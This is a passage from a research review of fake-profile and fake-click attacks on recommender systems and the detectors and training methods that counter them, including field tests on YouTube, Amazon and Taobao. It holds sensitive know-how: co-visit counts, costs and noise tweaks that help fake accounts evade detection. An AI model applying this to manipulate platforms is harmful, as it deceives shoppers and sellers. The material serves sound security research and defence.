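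A baseline's results also seem to depend on who runs it. In their own paper, Tang and colleagues' attack raised the hit ratio of obscure Gowalla venues from 0.05% to 1.83%. When a rival group ran it on Gowalla data with randomly chosen targets, the hit ratio rose from 1.19% to 1.35%, and another group initially measured no effect on Amazon books. List lengths, targets and data differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to less careful tuning. But researchers put the most work into their own attacks, and none now have a stake in making random and bandwagon profiles perform well.

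The optimising attackers also had far more data about the site than a random attack needs. The agentic system of Nguyen and colleagues (2026) uses feedback from the site during the attack as well. A language model coordinates a group of fake accounts over several rounds. It monitors what the site recommends to them and selects which should promote the target, which should rate ordinary items as cover and which should pause. Nguyen and colleagues report that the system promoted targets better than earlier attacks with the same budget. But an attacker who sees results after every round can correct mistakes, whereas a bandwagon attacker enters all the ratings once. The cover items are popular or related ones that a normal user might rate, much as in hand-made profiles.

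Equal numbers of accounts may not be the right comparison, because an attacker who skips optimisation can put that effort into creating more accounts. The NeuMF results allow a rough estimate of how many random accounts it takes to match an optimised attack on the two smaller data sets. For ordinary MovieLens-100K films, a 3% attack with random profiles had a hit ratio of 0.53%, against 0.46% for a 1% optimised attack. Three times as many random accounts were also enough for both kinds of target on Last.fm. For obscure films on MovieLens-100K, it took up to five times as many, or 47 accounts instead of nine. At the average American price of 26 cents per verification, the extra 38 accounts would cost about ten dollars.

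The estimate doesn't extend to larger attacks. A 3% optimised attack put obscure MovieLens-100K films on 1.11% of lists, and random profiles stayed far below that even at 5%, the largest size tested. Larger attacks also give a detector more fake accounts to find, and on a site with millions of users a fivefold increase means tens of thousands of extra registrations.

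## Experiments with limited knowledge and with detectors

Most of the experiments so far let the attacker read all or a large sample of the site's ratings, and most had no operator looking for fake accounts. A real attacker has to collect ratings from public pages and get the fake accounts past whatever checks the site runs.

### Collecting ratings from public pages

Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, simulated an attacker who starts with no data about the site. On many sites, an item's page shows who rated it, and a user's page shows what else that person rated. A crawler, a program that follows the links between these pages, can reconstruct the table of ratings. But sites slow down or block crawlers, so the attacker can visit only a small fraction of the pages and must choose them carefully.

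The simplest crawler picks a random page from those it has seen links to. A breadth-first crawler visits pages in the order it discovers them, so it explores everything near its starting point before moving on. The backlink method visits the page with the most links from pages already seen. Aiolli and colleagues added a variant, backlink++, which visits the page with the most ratings in total. Sites such as Booking.com show that number in their search results, so a crawler can read it without opening the page.

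The two backlink methods uncovered the most data, nearly always more than 60% on the smaller data sets. Aiolli and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could identify the nearest neighbours of a chosen user or item from the crawled ratings alone. At best, the crawlers recovered 65% of a neighbourhood on a mid-size data set and 90% on a small one. On MovieLens-1M, crawling 0.1% of the pages, or about ten pages, recovered less than 10% of a user's neighbours. The breadth-first crawler did well at this task despite its poor coverage. People with similar tastes have rated the same items and are therefore only two links apart, so exploring around a group helps an attacker learn that group's favourites.

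Aiolli and colleagues then built random, average, bandwagon and sampling profiles from crawls of 0.5% of the pages and used them to attack a nearest-neighbour recommender. Attack size and filler size were both 5%, and the target was a single, fairly popular item. On FilmTrust, a film site with 1,507 users, the attacks worked with every crawler except the random one. On the larger data sets, every attack built from crawled data failed. Predictions for the target rose by about one star on the three data sets with detailed results, but this mostly didn't lift it into anyone's top 10. They concluded that crawling gives a competitor useful knowledge but usually not enough for a successful attack.

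The failures may have little to do with the attacker's limited knowledge, though. On BookCrossing, a book data set with 1,891 users and 17,631 items, the attacks failed even when the attacker had the full rating table. Random and bandwagon profiles also need almost no crawled data, and only the sampling attack, which copies real users, depends on collecting their ratings. The results are better evidence that these attacks have trouble getting an item into the top 10 when the catalogue is large than that secrecy protects a site.

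### Simulated customers

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) replaces the missing data with a language model's general knowledge. Its attack, Agent4SR, gives the model the target's title and category and prompts it to describe a persona who would like the target, including age, occupation, interests and rating habits. A second prompt checks that the persona would want the target, and a third picks a varied set of personas from a larger pool. The site then shows each fake account several batches of items. The account chooses and rates items as its persona would, using its most recent and most similar earlier ratings as context, and gives the target the top rating.

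The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind current ones, and tested the attack on samples of Amazon ratings for books, car accessories and pet supplies. The attack size was 5%, or 172 accounts for the 3,441 book buyers. The table gives hit ratios for top-10 lists, averaged over ten targets, on non-negative matrix factorisation and a neural version of matrix factorisation.

| Profiles | Books, factor model | Car, factor model | Pets, factor model | Books, neural | Car, neural | Pets, neural |
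|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Average | 6.9% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Bandwagon | 7.3% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Average-over-popular | 8.1% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 14.6% |
| "Segment" | 18.9% | 3.2% | 11.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Agent4SR | 18.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 18.9% |

Random profiles beat bandwagon profiles in all six columns and in all six measurements of prediction shift. Most results on click data in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* and in Qiao and colleagues' tests show the reverse. Bandwagon profiles may do worse with star ratings because they give bestsellers the same five stars as the target, so the bestsellers compete with the target more strongly than fillers with ordinary ratings do.

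The row labelled "segment" is misleading because the researchers lacked suitable data and used the most popular items as the selected items, whatever their subject. They gave random fillers one star, which made this a bandwagon profile with lower-rated fillers. Against the factor model, it matched the simulated customers for books and beat them for pet supplies, without using a language model. Against the neural model, it was the weakest attack in two of the three columns, so it would be a risky choice for an attacker who didn't know which model the site used.

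Agent4SR was the most consistent of the attacks, and having coherent personas seems to matter. In a separate test on a recommender that also uses reviews, replacing the inferred personas with random ones cut the hit ratio for books from 1.12% to 0.78%. The simulation showed the fake accounts popular items more often, which gave them some information about popularity. That information can't explain the whole advantage, since average-over-popular profiles also use it and did about as well as random profiles.

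In this experiment, random profiles put a book on the recommendation lists of about 340 of 3,441 people, and the attacker needed hardly any knowledge of the site. The data are almost as sparse as those from BookCrossing, where every attack failed. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't protect a site, and the smaller catalogue or the different type of recommender must account for some of the difference in results.

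### Traces that a recipe leaves

Fake profiles built by a rule share features that few real profiles have. Williams described several of these features and trained a classifier to combine them.

Some features concern the ratings. Random fillers ignore the general opinion of each item, while average fillers follow it more closely than any real person does. Segment and love/hate profiles have an unnatural gap between the ratings of the items they praise and those of everything else. Other features concern the choice of items, which Yang measured with figures such as the share of popular items in a profile. In the ten-book shop, the five most popular books have 91% of all ratings. The random and average profiles each contain five books, but only two of these popular ones. The bandwagon profile contains three of them and the average-over-popular profile four.

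Comparing accounts reveals more. Average profiles resemble one another because they are all based on the same item means, and bandwagon profiles repeat the same bestsellers. Most importantly, all the fake profiles in an attack share a target. One profile may resemble an average attack by chance, as Williams noted, but chance probably doesn't explain a thousand that all favour the same item. Timing can also help, since a real user wouldn't enter 100 considered ratings in a minute.

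The best-known single measure is rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA. For a user $u$ who has rated $N_u$ items,

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

where $I_u$ is the set of those items, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $n_i$ is the number of people who have rated it. Disagreeing with the majority about a bestseller adds almost nothing. Disagreeing about an obscure item adds a lot, and that is what an attacker who pushes an obscure item must do.

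Take the random profile from the ten-book shop, which gives C, D, H, I and T the ratings 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5. Its RDMA is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{0.9}{200}+\frac{2.2}{120}+\frac{1.8}{25}+\frac{1.4}{15}+\frac{2.0}{5}\right)\approx0.118$$

The target alone contributes 0.08 of this. The next table compares the profiles with that of a real horror fan who gives A, B, C, E and F the ratings 3, 5, 5, 5 and 2. In the right-hand column, the target's average and number of ratings include five-star ratings from ten fake accounts, while the other books' figures are unchanged.

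| Profile | RDMA, from the shop's original figures | RDMA, after ten fake ratings of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Bandwagon | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Average-over-popular | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Real horror fan | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With the original figures, every fake profile stands out. Ten fake ratings raise the target's average from 3.0 to 4.3 and make it less obscure, so five-star ratings for it look normal. The average-over-popular profile then scores lower than the real customer. Williams found a similar effect in tests on MovieLens-100K, where the classifier caught a smaller share of random, average and bandwagon profiles as attacks grew. Segment profiles were very hard to detect at an attack size of 0.5% but became easier to detect as more near-copies accumulated.

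Aiolli and colleagues flagged any account whose RDMA, or whose variance around the average rating, differed significantly from that of real users. When the attacker had used the full rating table, this method caught 98% to 100% of random, average and bandwagon profiles on three data sets. It caught only 7% to 10% of sampling profiles. These figures are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, the share of real users flagged by mistake, because a detector that flagged every account would also catch every fake.

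On BookCrossing, the same test caught at most 32% of the profiles made from crawled data. This may be because a crawler tends to find items that many people have rated, and RDMA gives little weight to disagreements about such items. If so, the attacker's limited knowledge of the site made the fake profiles harder to catch, although they also achieved nothing on BookCrossing.

### Detection by principal components

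RDMA is calculated for one account at a time. Mehta and Nejdl's detector, PCA-VarSelect, instead compares each account with the main patterns in all users' ratings. It finds these patterns with principal component analysis, which some recommenders also use to compress ratings.

Suppose users rate four films, and the ratings are rescaled so that 1 means "above this user's average" and −1 means "below it". Anna and Ben both have 1, 1, −1, −1. Carla has the opposite, −1, −1, 1, 1. A fake account with random ratings has 1, −1, 1, −1. Multiplying two users' rescaled ratings film by film and averaging the products gives their covariance, which is 1 for Anna and Ben, −1 for Anna and Carla, and 0 for the fake account and anyone else. The first principal component is the set of weights on users that captures the most shared variation. Here the squared weights are one-third each for Anna, Ben and Carla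 and 0 for the fake account. The detector adds up each account's squared weights over the first few components and flags the accounts with the lowest totals.

The method doesn't flag Carla because tastes that run against a pattern are still part of it. But a real user whose tastes were unrelated to the others' would also score 0 and be flagged. The method also fails if the fakes are numerous and alike. Four identical copies of the fake account would share more variation than the three real users do, so the first component would describe the fakes, and Anna, Ben and Carla would score 0 on it. Average-over-popular profiles should be harder to catch than random ones because their ratings follow general opinion on films that many people have rated, and so fit the real users' patterns.

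### A detector that reads titles

All these methods use only numerical data. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds the items' titles and descriptions. Its detector first selects accounts whose positions on principal components are unusually similar to another account's, or that choose unusually many unpopular items. A language model then assesses whether one person could plausibly have chosen the items on each selected account's list. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on labelled real and fake accounts, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for classifying a real one as fake.

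The table compares it with older detectors and with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger language model with no special training. Each cell gives the share of fake accounts caught, then the false-alarm rate. CBS spreads suspicion from one account to connected accounts, while GAGE and DGA-MFCA look for groups of accounts that act together.

| Detector | MovieLens-1M, random | MovieLens-1M, bandwagon | Amazon clothing, random | Amazon clothing, bandwagon |
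|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 53% / 16.0% | 75% / 16.4% | 78% / 31.0% | 0% / 31.8% |
| CBS | 93% / 1.6% | 95% / 1.6% | 95% / 1.6% | 80% / 1.7% |
| GAGE | 0% / 27.6% | 100% / 23.2% | 85% / 17.4% | 88% / 1.0% |
| DGA-MFCA | 100% / 12.0% | 28% / 11.9% | 0% / 7.7% | 97% / 9.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 90% / 0.7% | 93% / 0.7% | 98% / 2.2% | 78% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.5% | 98% / 0.5% |

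The older detectors were inconsistent. On MovieLens-1M, GAGE caught every bandwagon profile but no random ones, and DGA-MFCA did nearly the opposite. Even these simple attacks can therefore evade a detector that looks for the wrong pattern. The language models were much more consistent, and even the untrained one did well, which suggests that a random list of films or clothes looks incoherent to a reader.

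SemanticShield's perfect scores come from a small number of cases. An attack size of 1% means 60 fake profiles on MovieLens-1M, and SemanticShield's detection rates on the other data sets are also multiples of one-sixtieth, so those tests probably used 60 fakes too. A detector that misses one fake in 20 in the long run could still catch all 60 in a single test.

### Known recipes and unknown ones

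SemanticShield was trained on examples of the same six attacks used in most of its tests, on the same three data sets. Williams's classifier was also trained on a mixture of known attack types. Such tests measure how well a detector recognises the types of attack it was trained on, but a real attacker can switch to a different type after an account gets caught.

Small changes to attack profiles can be enough to evade a classifier. Williams tried three on average profiles. Giving the target four stars instead of five made little difference. Shifting all of a profile's filler ratings up or down by a random amount, or adding a little random noise to each, cut the share of short profiles that the classifier caught by more than 37%. For random profiles that demoted an item, the drop was over 50%. An attacker needs no new knowledge to make these changes, which take a few lines of code.

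Williams argued that a detector for known attack recipes is still useful because those recipes come from studying the algorithms, so attacks that depart from them should be weaker and need more accounts. That was reasonable in 2006, but optimised attacks have since departed from the recipes and often outperformed them against trained models.

Li and colleagues tested SemanticShield on two attacks that it hadn't trained on, and it caught between 97% and 100% of the fakes. This is good evidence that it learned more than six fixed patterns. But neither attack was designed to fool a detector that reads item titles. The tests didn't include Agent4SR, which picks items to suit a persona, or segment profiles on click data, which can consist entirely of horror films. Both might look more coherent than many real people's histories.

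### False alarms when fakes are rare

A false-alarm rate applies to all the real users, who vastly outnumber the fakes. If a share $p$ of accounts is fake, and a detector catches a share $d$ of the fakes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the real users, then the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

On MovieLens-1M, SemanticShield flags 0.1% of real users, or about six, along with 60 fakes, so 91% of the users it flags are fake. On a site with a million real users and 100 fakes, the same rates would flag 1,000 real users along with the 100 fakes, and the share of flagged users who are fake would fall to 9%. PCA-VarSelect would flag about 160,000 real users on that site and catch 53 of the fakes.

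How much it matters that a detector flags real users depends on what the operator does with the flagged accounts. Williams excluded them when calculating other people's predictions. On data without any attack, this removed about 3% of real users and raised the mean absolute error from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which was not a statistically significant difference. Suspending 3% of customers would be more serious. The average error also doesn't show which users get worse predictions. Detectors tend to flag people with unusual tastes, and collaborative filtering is especially valuable to them because it can find others who share those tastes.

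Because the fake profiles share a target, an operator could reduce false accusations by looking for items that are far more common among flagged accounts than among other users. Suppose each of the 1,000 wrongly flagged users has rated 100 items out of 100,000. A typical item then appears in about one of their profiles, while the attacker's target appears in all 100 fake ones. The operator could therefore find the attack without judging every account correctly. An attacker could respond by promoting several items with a few accounts each, but this would weaken the push for each item.

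### Training a model to withstand fake profiles

An operator can also leave the fakes in the data and try to limit their effect. Adversarial training does this without any assumption about the recipe. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

$\Theta$ stands for all the latent factors, and $\Delta$ is a small change to them, chosen at each step to worsen the fit the most. The model has to fit the data well both with and without the worst change of size $\epsilon$. Fake profiles work by shifting the factors, so this training is intended to make the model depend less on the factors' exact values.

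In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified system with one item, a step of adversarial training lowers the recommendation error more than an ordinary step, with or without fake users in the data. They also found that the largest change a user's factors can tolerate grows with the size of those factors, so their method, PamaCF, allows larger changes for users with larger factors. The next table gives its results on matrix factorisation, as hit ratios for top-50 lists. The targets were obscure items that had appeared on nobody's list before the attack.

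| Data and attack | Ordinary training | Older adversarial training | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| Yelp, random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.010% |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.028% |
| MIND news, random | 0.032% | 0.083% | 0.012% |
| MIND news, bandwagon | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.016% |

PamaCF cut the effect of the hand-made attacks by about half on Gowalla and by 62% to 91% on the other two data sets. It did not stop them completely, but even without a defence they had reached fewer than one user in 500. The older method, which allows the same change to everyone's factors, made the attacks more effective in three of the six rows. Whether adversarial training is safe therefore depends on the details of the method.

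Making a recommender more robust usually makes it worse in other ways, as with the rule-based recommender that couldn't recommend half the catalogue. PamaCF instead made recommendations more accurate. On Gowalla without an attack, it raised the share of relevant items that appeared in users' top 20 from 11.4% to 13.5%. Unlike a detector, it might therefore be worth adopting for accuracy alone, even if an operator isn't worried about attacks.

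Zhang and colleagues also ran a detector, GraphRfi, on the same data. On Gowalla, both hand-made attacks were slightly more effective with GraphRfi than with no defence, although the differences were within the variation between runs. PamaCF's advantage was less clear against optimised profiles. On Yelp, it reduced the reach of an optimised attack called DP from 0.223% to 0.135% of users, but this was still nearly five times the reach of bandwagon profiles against the same defence.

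## Evidence from deployed platforms

In the experiments so far, researchers added fake profiles to data sets that no customer was using. On working sites, people fake reviews and traffic as well as profiles. Fake reviews raise a product's average score, and fake traffic raises its view count or its place in a popularity chart. Every visitor sees those changes, whereas a fake profile changes what the site recommends to particular people.

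One fake account can have several of these effects or only one. An account that rates a single product raises that product's average without becoming similar to any other customer. A bot that opens one video a thousand times raises its view count without linking it to other videos.

Lam and Riedl gave two early examples of faked opinions. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted new films with quotes from invented critics, and some eBay members bought good feedback from other members. Both cases show that sellers will pay for false praise, but neither involved recommendations based on a customer's tastes.

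### The evangelist's book on Amazon

In the best-known case from a recommender system, in December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American television evangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men under the heading "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a repost of a story from the news site CNET, Amazon removed the link after someone notified the company. A spokeswoman said an investigation had found that "these results were not that of hundreds of customers" visiting both items while shopping.

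Amazon's quoted statement rules out a crowd of ordinary shoppers but doesn't name a cause. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* inferred that hackers had tampered with the recommendations. Van Roy and Yan later cited the case as manipulation, though perhaps without a commercial motive. A few people may have opened both pages repeatedly as a joke, or a program may have done it. Even a handful of genuine visits might have been enough if few people had looked at Robertson's book together with anything else. These sources don't show who was responsible or how many visits or accounts it took.

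The case is therefore good evidence that a strange link could appear on a large shop's pages, but only weak evidence about shilling. The list was also part of the book's page, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone's personal recommendations on Amazon changed.

### The search on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl operated MovieLens, so they could check a real system. After one user raised suspicions about new films, they "looked hard" for ratings that resembled shilling and had found none by 2004.

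Lam and Riedl didn't describe how they searched MovieLens for attacks, so it is hard to know what they could have detected. Their own simulated attackers, who rated every film, would have been obvious. A few dozen accounts with short profiles might have escaped notice, and Lam and Riedl warned that operators like themselves might already be under successful attack without knowing it. MovieLens also sells nothing, so a film distributor had less to gain from attacking it than from attacking a shop's site. The result makes large, crude attacks on MovieLens unlikely in those years but provides little evidence about attacks on shops.

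### Fake co-visits on five live services

The broadest field test came in 2017 from Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. They attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Such lists rely on co-visits, which are cases where somebody views two items in the same browser session. If $w_{i,j}$ is the number of co-visits of items $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their total visits, the similarity is

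$$s_{i,j}=\frac{w_{i,j}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

In the methods the companies published, $f$ was $w_iw_j$ for YouTube and amounted to $\sqrt{w_iw_j}$ for Amazon. The attacker repeatedly opens the target together with another item, called an anchor, until the target enters the anchor's list.

Suppose the last place on an anchor's list belongs to a rival video with 4,000 views, 60 of them co-visits with the anchor, and the target has 1,000 views. With YouTube's formula, the target needs 16 fake co-visits to displace the rival, because 16 is a larger share of the target's new total of 1,016 views than 60 is of 4,000. With Amazon's formula, it needs 31. The anchor's popularity cancels out of both comparisons. A target that nobody had viewed could take the place with a single co-visit, but YouTube's published method excluded videos with too few views.

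Each fake co-visit also adds to the target's own views, which limits how widely an attacker can spread the links. If every list required a share of 1.5%, as in this example, the target could appear on at most 66 lists under YouTube's formula, because the shares can't total more than 100%.

Yang and colleagues spent about a week estimating quantities the sites kept hidden, then attacked for three weeks from one server. They chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each service. Their program varied its timing and switched between more than 100 internet addresses through a service that cost about $10 a month. On YouTube, it made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or 100,000 in three weeks, and played the videos for about three minutes to make the views more likely to count.

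Each promoted YouTube video appeared, on average, on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, called anchors, and over half of the attempted links succeeded. Those anchors had already received more than 600,000 views in total, but that figure doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted video. Yang and colleagues did not report clicks on the promoted videos or a comparison with similar videos they had left alone. They also chose anchors with 500 to 10,000 views, because very popular ones would have needed more computing power than they had.

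The other services were harder to attack. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts by hand, and their attacks succeeded less often than on YouTube. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others, though some entries never moved, possibly because businesses had paid for them. LinkedIn required so much personal detail that the team used five real people's accounts, and each target was added to about 15 lists. Amazon showed a view-based list only for items with few recent sales and based the list on purchases for the rest. When a successful anchor lost its view-based list, the researchers dropped that anchor from their statistics.

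Most of this evidence concerns recommendation lists shown with items, but one experiment tested personal recommendations. Yang and colleagues registered 25 YouTube accounts as victims and had each one watch up to 100 random videos, liking some of them or subscribing to their channels. The attacker knew only those likes and subscriptions, and used the corresponding videos as anchors. Over ten repetitions with different targets, the target appeared in more accounts' top ten recommendations as the number of fake co-visits increased.

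This is direct evidence that false behaviour could change personal recommendations on a major live service. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the accounts were new and had short histories. YouTube has many more videos to recommend from when a person has years of viewing history, and the target would have to compete with them. Other users' recommendations were not measured.

Yang and colleagues tested simple rules for choosing anchors only on an artificial network of 100,000 items, not in the live tests. One rule linked the target to the most popular item, then to the next most popular, and another picked anchors at random. Both exposed the target to fewer visits than the optimised choice did, regardless of what the attacker knew about the system. Popular anchors require more fake co-visits because the items already on their recommendation lists tend to have many co-visits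 too.

### Borrowed browsers

An attacker may be able to use real people's accounts instead of fake ones. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied attackers who control a Wi-Fi hotspot, router or proxy server and alter the unencrypted web pages that pass through it. The altered page makes the reader's browser open, for example, a YouTube video in an invisible window. If the reader is logged in, YouTube records a visit from a genuine account with an established history. Encrypting YouTube's pages doesn't prevent this, because the attacker alters a different site's page.

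Zhang and colleagues tested promotion attacks on YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and a Chinese app store, and described manipulation as "feasible and sometimes effective". For ethical reasons, they tried the router attack on personal profiles only against a few of their own accounts, and used automated programs for the fake co-visits. The study therefore supports the YouTube result on personal recommendations but does not show how many ordinary users an attacker could reach.

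### Fake clicks on Taobao

Evidence of what real attackers do comes mainly from Taobao. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) described an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails" in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. In this attack, fake clicks connect a poor-quality product with popular ones so that the site recommends it to the popular products' customers. This is essentially a bandwagon profile made of clicks, and it is the closest match on a deployed platform to the popular-item attacks in the experiments.

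*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the same attack with data from Taobao. Some of the authors worked for Alibaba, which owns Taobao. The paper attributed the attack to organised groups, including crowd workers. The next table shows its two data sets, in which each link records that a customer clicked on a product.

| Data set | Customers | Products | Links | Labelled fraudulent | Labelled legitimate | Unlabelled |
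|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB | 996,090 | 381,611 | 3,085,653 | 0.62% | 3.53% | 95.85% |
| TC | 532,345 | 239,840 | 1,050,000 | 2.86% | 11.43% | 85.71% |

The fraudulent links number about 19,000 in TB and 30,000 in TC, but these figures don't measure how common fraud is on Taobao, because most links are unlabelled and may include any amount of fraud. Some labels came from Taobao's experts, who examined cases by hand. Others came from unusually dense groups of customers and products, where the team marked clicks as attacks even if the experts weren't completely convinced. The researchers also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under agreed rules, so some of the fraud in the data was staged.

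The labels also favour detectors that search for dense groups, because the team looked for fraud in such groups and automatically counted a link as normal if its customer or product had no other links. One older detector of this kind found every labelled fraudulent link in the TB test set, which may reflect how the labels were made as much as how well the detector works.

Yu and colleagues measured how well detectors reproduced the labels, but they didn't compare customers' recommendations with and without the fake clicks, so the data can't show how many people saw a promoted product because of those clicks. The study does establish that a large shop treats popular-item co-clicks as a practical problem worth its experts' time. Sellers may keep paying for such clicks because they work, because they are cheap, or because click vendors promise results.

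The same study had to simulate the attack with fake ratings. Yu and colleagues took records of how much Bitcoin traders trusted one another and added false accounts that gave the targets top ratings. This test was also a controlled experiment, although the original ratings came from real trading platforms.

### Why outsiders can measure so little

Platforms rarely publish what they know about manipulated recommendations. A detailed account would help attackers and might embarrass the company. Outsiders can see an item's public list but not other people's personal recommendations, so the field tests relied on accounts the researchers had created. Larger tests would be more informative but would interfere with real customers. Yang and colleagues knew of no way to get their results without affecting the live systems, so they kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

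Even a visible change in the recommendation lists can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict, from public information, whether one item would appear on another's list. The strongest predictor on all four services was how many recommendations the two items already shared. On YouTube, the second strongest was whether they had the same publisher. A video may therefore rise because of its publisher, its new genuine viewers or the fake ones. Yang and colleagues also saw a delay of one to two days between an attack and a change in the lists, and other events could affect the lists in that time.

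In 2017, none of the five services that Yang and colleagues attacked used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that distinguish people from programs. Sites' defences change, so the attacks' success rates can't be carried over to the same companies' systems in 2026. Some protections last longer because they make false data expensive. For example, Yang and colleagues didn't attack recommendation lists based on purchases because they would have had to buy the products.

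### What a percentage means on a large site

Experiments usually report attack size as a percentage, which doesn't show how much work an attack would take on a large platform. The next table applies two common attack sizes to a site with a million users. It assumes 30 filler items plus the target in each profile, the average American price of 26 cents for a verified account, and 4,800 clicks a day, the daily number of fake co-visits in the YouTube test.

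| Attack size | Accounts | Cost of verification | Clicks to enter | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $2,600 | 310,000 | 65 days |
| 0.05% | 500 | $130 | 15,500 | 3 days |

Verification is cheap at either size. Keeping 10,000 accounts active for two months while they all promote the same product is harder, because one successful check can expose the whole group. An attack with accounts equal to 0.05% of users is much more plausible. *IndirectAD* used close to that proportion, with ten accounts among about 22,000 users, but reached only about a dozen people. On a site with 100 million users, even 0.05% would require 50,000 accounts.

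Expressing an attack's size as a percentage of all users can also overstate what an attacker needs. The effect of a fake co-visit depends only on the number of genuine visits to a few items, so the 16 co-visits in the earlier example would be enough whether the site had a million users or a billion. Similarly, in an attack on a user-based neighbour method, 500 fake accounts could easily outnumber the real customers who have rated a niche book.
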